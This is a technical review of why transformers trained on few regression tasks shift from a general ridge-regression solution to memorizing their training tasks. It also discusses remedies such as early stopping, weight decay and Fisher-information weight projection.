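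The early leveling-off in Wurgaft and colleagues' networks was probably not due to lost plasticity, because gradually lowering the learning rate sometimes moved the networks further toward dMMSE. Wurgaft and colleagues draw what they call a very rough parallel with Gibbs sampling, a random search method that is more likely to find the best solution if its temperature falls slowly. On this view, the random movement of the weights at a constant learning rate keeps the network from reaching the memorizing solution. This is plausible if that solution requires precisely set weights.

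### Loss barriers between networks

A network might also stay near ridge because a region of high loss separates it from the memorizing solution. Raventós and colleagues looked for such regions with a test of linear mode connectivity, which asks whether the loss stays low on the straight line between two networks' weights. For two sets of weights w₁ and w₂, they define the barrier as

L((w₁ + w₂)/2) − ½·[L(w₁) + L(w₂)]

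For example, the loss (w² − 1)² has minima at −1 and +1. The loss halfway between them is 1, so the barrier is 1. If the barrier is close to zero, the two networks plausibly lie in the same basin, a connected region of low loss.

For each M, Raventós and colleagues trained four copies of their smaller network on different draws of the tasks, along with four copies on unlimited tasks. They kept all other random choices the same, including the starting weights. They computed the barrier for all 16 pairings of a finite-task network with an unlimited-task network, using the loss on the finite-task network's training tasks. They used the six pairs of unlimited-task networks as a baseline.

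The barriers were small for networks trained on about 2¹³ (8,192) tasks or more and large for those trained on fewer. Networks trained on many tasks were also closer to the unlimited-task networks in weight space. They therefore share a basin with the general solution, and they resemble it in their weights as well as in their ridge-like predictions.

This result shows that the networks are in the ridge basin when training stops, but it doesn't explain why they stay there. A network would also be there if it lacked the capacity to memorize the training tasks, or if it needed ten times as much training to do so.

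A barrier on the straight line between two networks' weights also does not prevent training from taking a curved path around it. With a few hundred tasks, the same kind of network approaches ridge and then moves toward dMMSE, although a large barrier separates its final weights from those of the unlimited-task networks. The boundary in this test is also somewhat higher than the threshold of 2,048 to 4,096 tasks. With 4,096 tasks, a network's predictions can get steadily closer to ridge even though a barrier still separates its final weights from those of the unlimited-task networks.

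### A vanishing reward

In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, the time of the shift goes to infinity as the loss gap between ridge and dMMSE goes to zero. They conclude that with enough tasks, generalization could persist however long training lasts. But the gap is positive for every finite number of tasks, so the formula always gives a finite time, though that time can be longer than any feasible training run.

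However, the gap is still well above zero at the measured thresholds. In the setting of Raventós and colleagues, the gap with 16,384 tasks is, by a rough estimate, between a third and a half of the gap with 64 tasks. A network at the threshold could therefore still lower its training loss considerably by memorizing the training tasks.

As the number of training tasks M grows, the immediate loss reduction from leaving ridge shrinks much faster than the total loss gap. In Turnbull and Simon's account, a model leaves ridge by learning the higher cumulants of its training tasks, whose entries are of order 1/√M. Learning such a term reduces the loss in proportion to the square of its size, or to 1/M. Going from 256 to 16,384 tasks therefore cuts the loss reduction from the earliest corrections to ridge by a factor of 64, while the total loss gap falls only about two- or threefold. Most of the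 possible loss reduction then depends on finer details of the task set, which the model learns later.

Among Turnbull and Simon's transformers trained on 256 tasks, the one whose tasks had almost no fourth cumulant stayed near ridge regression throughout its short run. This is the best evidence for this explanation, because the number of tasks alone cannot account for the result.

The threshold's rise with dimension also fits a reward-based explanation, because the gap between ridge and dMMSE is wider in higher dimensions, so a network gains more from memorizing.

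A small reward and too little training are parts of one explanation, because the reward determines how much training a network needs. For regression, this seems to me the most likely reason for the threshold, with capacity becoming the main reason at still larger M. The main difficulty is that the threshold did not move when Raventós and colleagues quadrupled the training, so the explanation holds only if the time of departure grows very steeply near the threshold.

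### Experiments that would separate the explanations

A longer run alone would settle the matter only if the network did leave ridge. If it stayed, every explanation would survive. Three other experiments could distinguish between them, using a network like Carroll and colleagues', whose learning rate is constant after warmup:

- **Growing the task set.** Start with a network that has memorized 128 tasks and add new tasks a few at a time until it has 512. This removes the need to leave the ridge solution.
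- **Switching to few tasks.** Take checkpoints from a run on unlimited tasks, some before and some after the fall in the LLC, and continue training each on 64 tasks.
- **Changing the cumulants.** Train on 512 tasks with the usual mean and covariance but a larger fourth cumulant.

| Explanation | Growing the task set | Switching to few tasks | Changing the cumulants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little capacity | The network loses its advantage over ridge | Early and late checkpoints both memorize | Little change |
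| Loss of the ability to change | Memorization may fail if it requires late changes | Only early checkpoints memorize readily | Little change, unless the shift now starts before the loss of plasticity |
| Small reward and too little training | The network keeps its advantage over ridge | Early and late checkpoints both memorize | The network leaves ridge sooner |

Growing the task set is the most informative of the three. If a network can memorize 512 tasks with a training loss well below ridge regression's, and retains them during further training, then the memorizing solution exists and is stable in that network. This would leave unexplained why training from random weights doesn't reach that solution in the same number of steps.

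A simpler check, which requires no new training, is to take the networks that finished between ridge and dMMSE and measure their distances to both solutions separately for each training task. This would show whether the networks had shifted partway on every task or memorized only some tasks.

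## Ways to keep or recover the general solution

Reducing the higher cumulants of the task set delays a network's departure from ridge regression, but this requires being able to choose the training tasks. With a fixed task set, researchers can stop training early, penalize large weights, or edit the weights of a network that has already memorized the tasks. Editing also gives some evidence about what remains of the general solution in the network.

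### Early stopping

The simplest way to keep the general solution is to save the weights from the critical time and discard the rest of the run. The loss on the training tasks does not show when to stop, because it keeps falling while the network moves away from the ridge solution. A validation set of new sequences from the same tasks doesn't help either, since every training batch already consists of such sequences.

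Early stopping therefore needs a test on new tasks, such as the one Carroll and colleagues used to locate the critical time. Someone who cannot draw new tasks would have to hold some of the M training tasks out of training. That lowers task diversity, so the network would move away from the ridge solution sooner.

The stopped network's distance from ridge depends on M. Panwar and colleagues' networks matched ridge's loss only with 128 or more tasks. This may be because a network that departs from ridge slowly has time to finish learning regression first. In the earlier model of a slow departure, where the squared distance is (t/T)² + e^(−t), the squared distance at the best stopping time is 0.14 for T = 10 but only 0.006 for T = 100.

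Choosing a better time to stop training cannot remove every error. With few tasks, even a model stopped at the best time relies on a covariance that differs from the Gaussian's. Under Turnbull and Simon's theory of kernel regression, skewed training tasks also make the model start to memorize before it learns the degree-five term that would bring it closer to ridge, so no stopping time gives the model this term without some memorization.

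Early stopping also gives up the higher accuracy on the training tasks that memorization would bring.

### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, which has much the same effect as adding to the loss a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. With this penalty, dMMSE may no longer be the best solution for a finite task set. The general solution has a lower total loss if memorizing the tasks would raise the penalty more than it lowers the prediction error.

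Raventós and colleagues increased weight decay over three orders of magnitude in their standard network, and the task diversity threshold fell consistently. But the networks above the threshold also ended up further from ridge with each increase. The threshold marks the task diversity at which additional training data stops moving a network away from ridge, so a network above it can still predict poorly. Weight decay presumably also shrinks weights that an accurate ridge solution needs.

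Raventós and colleagues suggest that other, implicit forms of regularization may produce the threshold in networks trained without weight decay.

Regularization can also make in-context learning fade. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) analyzes a minimal model of in-context classification in which one attention parameter supports learning from the context. In-context learning fades only if there is a penalty on this parameter, though even a tiny one is enough. Without a penalty, the parameter keeps growing, ever more slowly, and in-context learning persists. Regression transformers can lose the general solution without regularization, since Carroll and colleagues observed transient ridge with weight decay set to zero.

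The effect of weight decay seems to depend on which weights it acts on. In the classification experiments of *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, in-context learning remained transient with weight decay on the attention layers alone, but lasted longer with weight decay on only the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. This fits the idea that the MLPs store the memorized associations. Too much weight decay made in-context learning transient again and also made the networks poor at using stored associations.

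### Fisher information

Early stopping and weight decay act during training. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, instead tried to recover the general solution from networks that had already memorized their tasks, without training them further. They used the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small changes in the weights affect a network's outputs. For a network that assigns a probability p(c | x) to each possible output c, the matrix is

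F = average over inputs x of Σ_c p(c | x)·s sᵀ, with s = ∇ log p(c | x)

where the gradient is taken with respect to the weights. A small change δ in the weights changes the output probabilities by about ½·δᵀFδ, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

This is the formula for classifiers. A regression network outputs a single number f, which one can treat as the mean of a Gaussian with variance σ². Then s = (y − f)·∇f/σ², and since (y − f)² averages σ² under that Gaussian, the matrix becomes

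F = (1/σ²) · average of ∇f ∇fᵀ

The eigenvectors of F are directions in weight space. The leading directions are those with the largest eigenvalues, and a small change along them alters the outputs most.

For example, let f = w₁a + w₂b, where a is +1 or −1 on every input, and b is +1 or −1 on 1% of inputs and zero on the rest. If the signs are random and σ² = 1, F is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.01, so the leading direction is w₁. Setting w₂ to zero changes the predictions for only 1% of inputs.

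Bernstein and colleagues expect memorized content to behave like w₂. The matrix is an average over examples, so directions that matter for all of them add up, while averaging divides the contribution of a direction that matters for only one example by the size of the dataset. It would divide a memorized task's contribution only by M, since each task supplies 1/M of the sequences. With few tasks, shared and memorized directions should therefore be much less separated than they are for one memorized image among 50,000.

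### How the projection works

The procedure edits one component of a trained network at a time, such as the MLP in one block:

1. Write the component's weights as a single vector θ.
2. Compute the Fisher matrix for these weights.
3. Find its eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … and sort them by eigenvalue, largest first.
4. Replace θ with Σ (u_i·θ)u_i, summed over the first k eigenvectors. This keeps the part of θ that lies along the k leading directions and sets the rest to zero.
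5. Leave all other components unchanged, and measure the loss on training tasks and new tasks for different values of k.

If k equals the number of weights in the component, the network does not change. Smaller values remove more.

The removed part of θ can be large, but the Fisher matrix describes only the effect of small changes, so a low eigenvalue does not guarantee that removing that direction will be harmless. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and leave it unexplained.

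They first tested the method on image classifiers trained to memorize 500 random images with random labels. Keeping about 45 directions in the first layer gave nearly the highest accuracy on real images, while the network recognized fewer than 30% of the memorized images. In the last layer, the two accuracies rose together, so the projection could not separate them.

### Results for a regression transformer

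The regression network has three blocks, each with an eight-head attention layer followed by an MLP. Its embedding size is 32, and it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. If the MLPs have the usual GPT-2 proportions, each has about 8,000 weights, few enough to compute its Fisher matrix exactly. The training tasks are a fixed set of M five-dimensional vectors, with M described only as small, and each sequence contains 20 pairs (x, y). The loss on new tasks first fell, then rose as the network memorized the training tasks.

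Bernstein and colleagues applied the projection to each component of the finished networks:

| Component | Loss on training tasks | Loss on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| MLP in block 2 | rises | falls |
| Attention in block 2 | rises | rises |
| Attention and MLP in blocks 1 and 3 | rises | rises |

Across 16 networks, projecting the MLP in block 2 closed about half the gap on new tasks between the fully trained network and the best early-stopped one. Only this MLP showed the trade-off, so the memorized information seems to be concentrated there, in directions with low Fisher eigenvalues.

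Projection is a weaker practical method than early stopping, which by definition closes the whole gap. Choosing the component and the value of k also requires a test on new tasks. But projection still works when nobody saved the network at the critical time.

Computing the Fisher matrix from different data might improve the result. In classifiers trained with some wrong labels, the separation was clearer when Bernstein and colleagues computed the matrix only from correctly labeled images. The closest equivalent in regression would be to compute it only from sequences with new tasks.

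### Why half the gap is hard to interpret

A lower loss on new tasks does not by itself show that the network has moved back toward ridge. It could also result from weaker predictions. Suppose that a memorizing network responds to a new task of length 1 with the nearest training task, also of length 1, and let r be the cosine of the angle between them. The squared error of its estimate is 2(1 − r). Multiplying the estimate by r reduces the error to 1 − r². If the early-stopped network has almost no error, this scaling closes a fraction

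(1 − r)/2

of the gap. With 16 training tasks in five dimensions, r is typically about 0.7, and scaling closes about 15% of the gap. With 4 tasks, r is about 0.47, and scaling closes about a quarter.

By this estimate, weaker predictions explain only part of the improvement unless M is very small. With very few tasks, even the best early-stopped network has a substantial error, so the gap is narrower and half of it is easier to close.

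A more direct test would recover the task vector that the projected network implicitly uses, as Panwar and colleagues did for intact networks. This vector should move toward the ridge regression estimate if the projection restores a general solution, but should become shorter without changing direction if the projection only weakens the predictions.

Bernstein and colleagues also analyze a linear model that suggests why projection might recover only part of the lost performance. Some of the model's inputs are informative. Another d inputs are pure noise, but they happen to correlate with labeling errors in a finite sample, so the fitted model uses them to memorize those errors. Removing these noise inputs after fitting always improves predictions on average. Projection, however, has to find them by their low variance. With n examples and r informative inputs (here a count, not the cosine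 above), it can separate an informative input from noise of variance 1 only if the input's variance exceeds

1 + √(d/(n − r))

For d = 100 and n − r = 400, this limit is 1.5. Informative inputs weaker than this mix with the noise, and projection discards part of both. A regression transformer could similarly lose weak but useful parts of its general solution along with the memorized tasks.

### What survives memorization

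If the projected network moves toward ridge, then some of the computation that works on new tasks survives memorization, because the network gets no further training and its behavior must come from the weights that remain. Bernstein and colleagues interpret the result as interference, in which memorizing components hide part of the network's ability to generalize.

The result does not show that a complete ridge circuit remains beside a separate memorizing one, because only half the performance returns and the experiment measures losses without tracing how the network computes its predictions. Projecting any attention layer worsens performance on both kinds of tasks, which suggests that both solutions rely on the same attention layers.

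Partial recovery also fits Turnbull and Simon's account, in which the general solution consists of the simplest parts of the memorizing one. A network that memorizes would still contain these parts, and removing the finer parts would make the network more general again. The projection result alone does not show whether this account is correct or whether the network has two competing circuits.

Circuit tracing gives more direct evidence, though for Markov chains instead of regression. Gibson and colleagues replaced the signal on one connection between components at a time with its average over a batch, and measured how much the predictions changed. This identified the connections that each solution needs:

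- In the general solution, the first attention layer looks up the previous state at every position. The second finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads off which states followed them.
- In the memorizing solution, the first attention layer also looks up the previous state. The second averages information over the whole sequence, and the MLP after it decodes this average.

To confirm the role of the average, Gibson and colleagues took the average from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it into the network while the network processed a sequence from another chain. The network then predicted according to the first chain.

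The two solutions share their first step but use the second attention layer differently. In the memorizing phase, this layer no longer searches for matching states, so only part of the general circuit survives. Removing memorized content from the last MLP would probably not restore the rest, because the attention pattern it needs is gone. The partial recovery in regression suggests that more of the general solution may survive in that setting, perhaps because both solutions can use similar summaries of the examples.

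*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) studies how a single layer of multi-head attention performs in-context regression. That model has no MLP, so it cannot show what happens to a general solution when an MLP memorizes the tasks. Tracing the circuits of one regression transformer at three points (at its critical time, after memorization, and after projection) would show which connections persist and whether the projection restores any that were lost.
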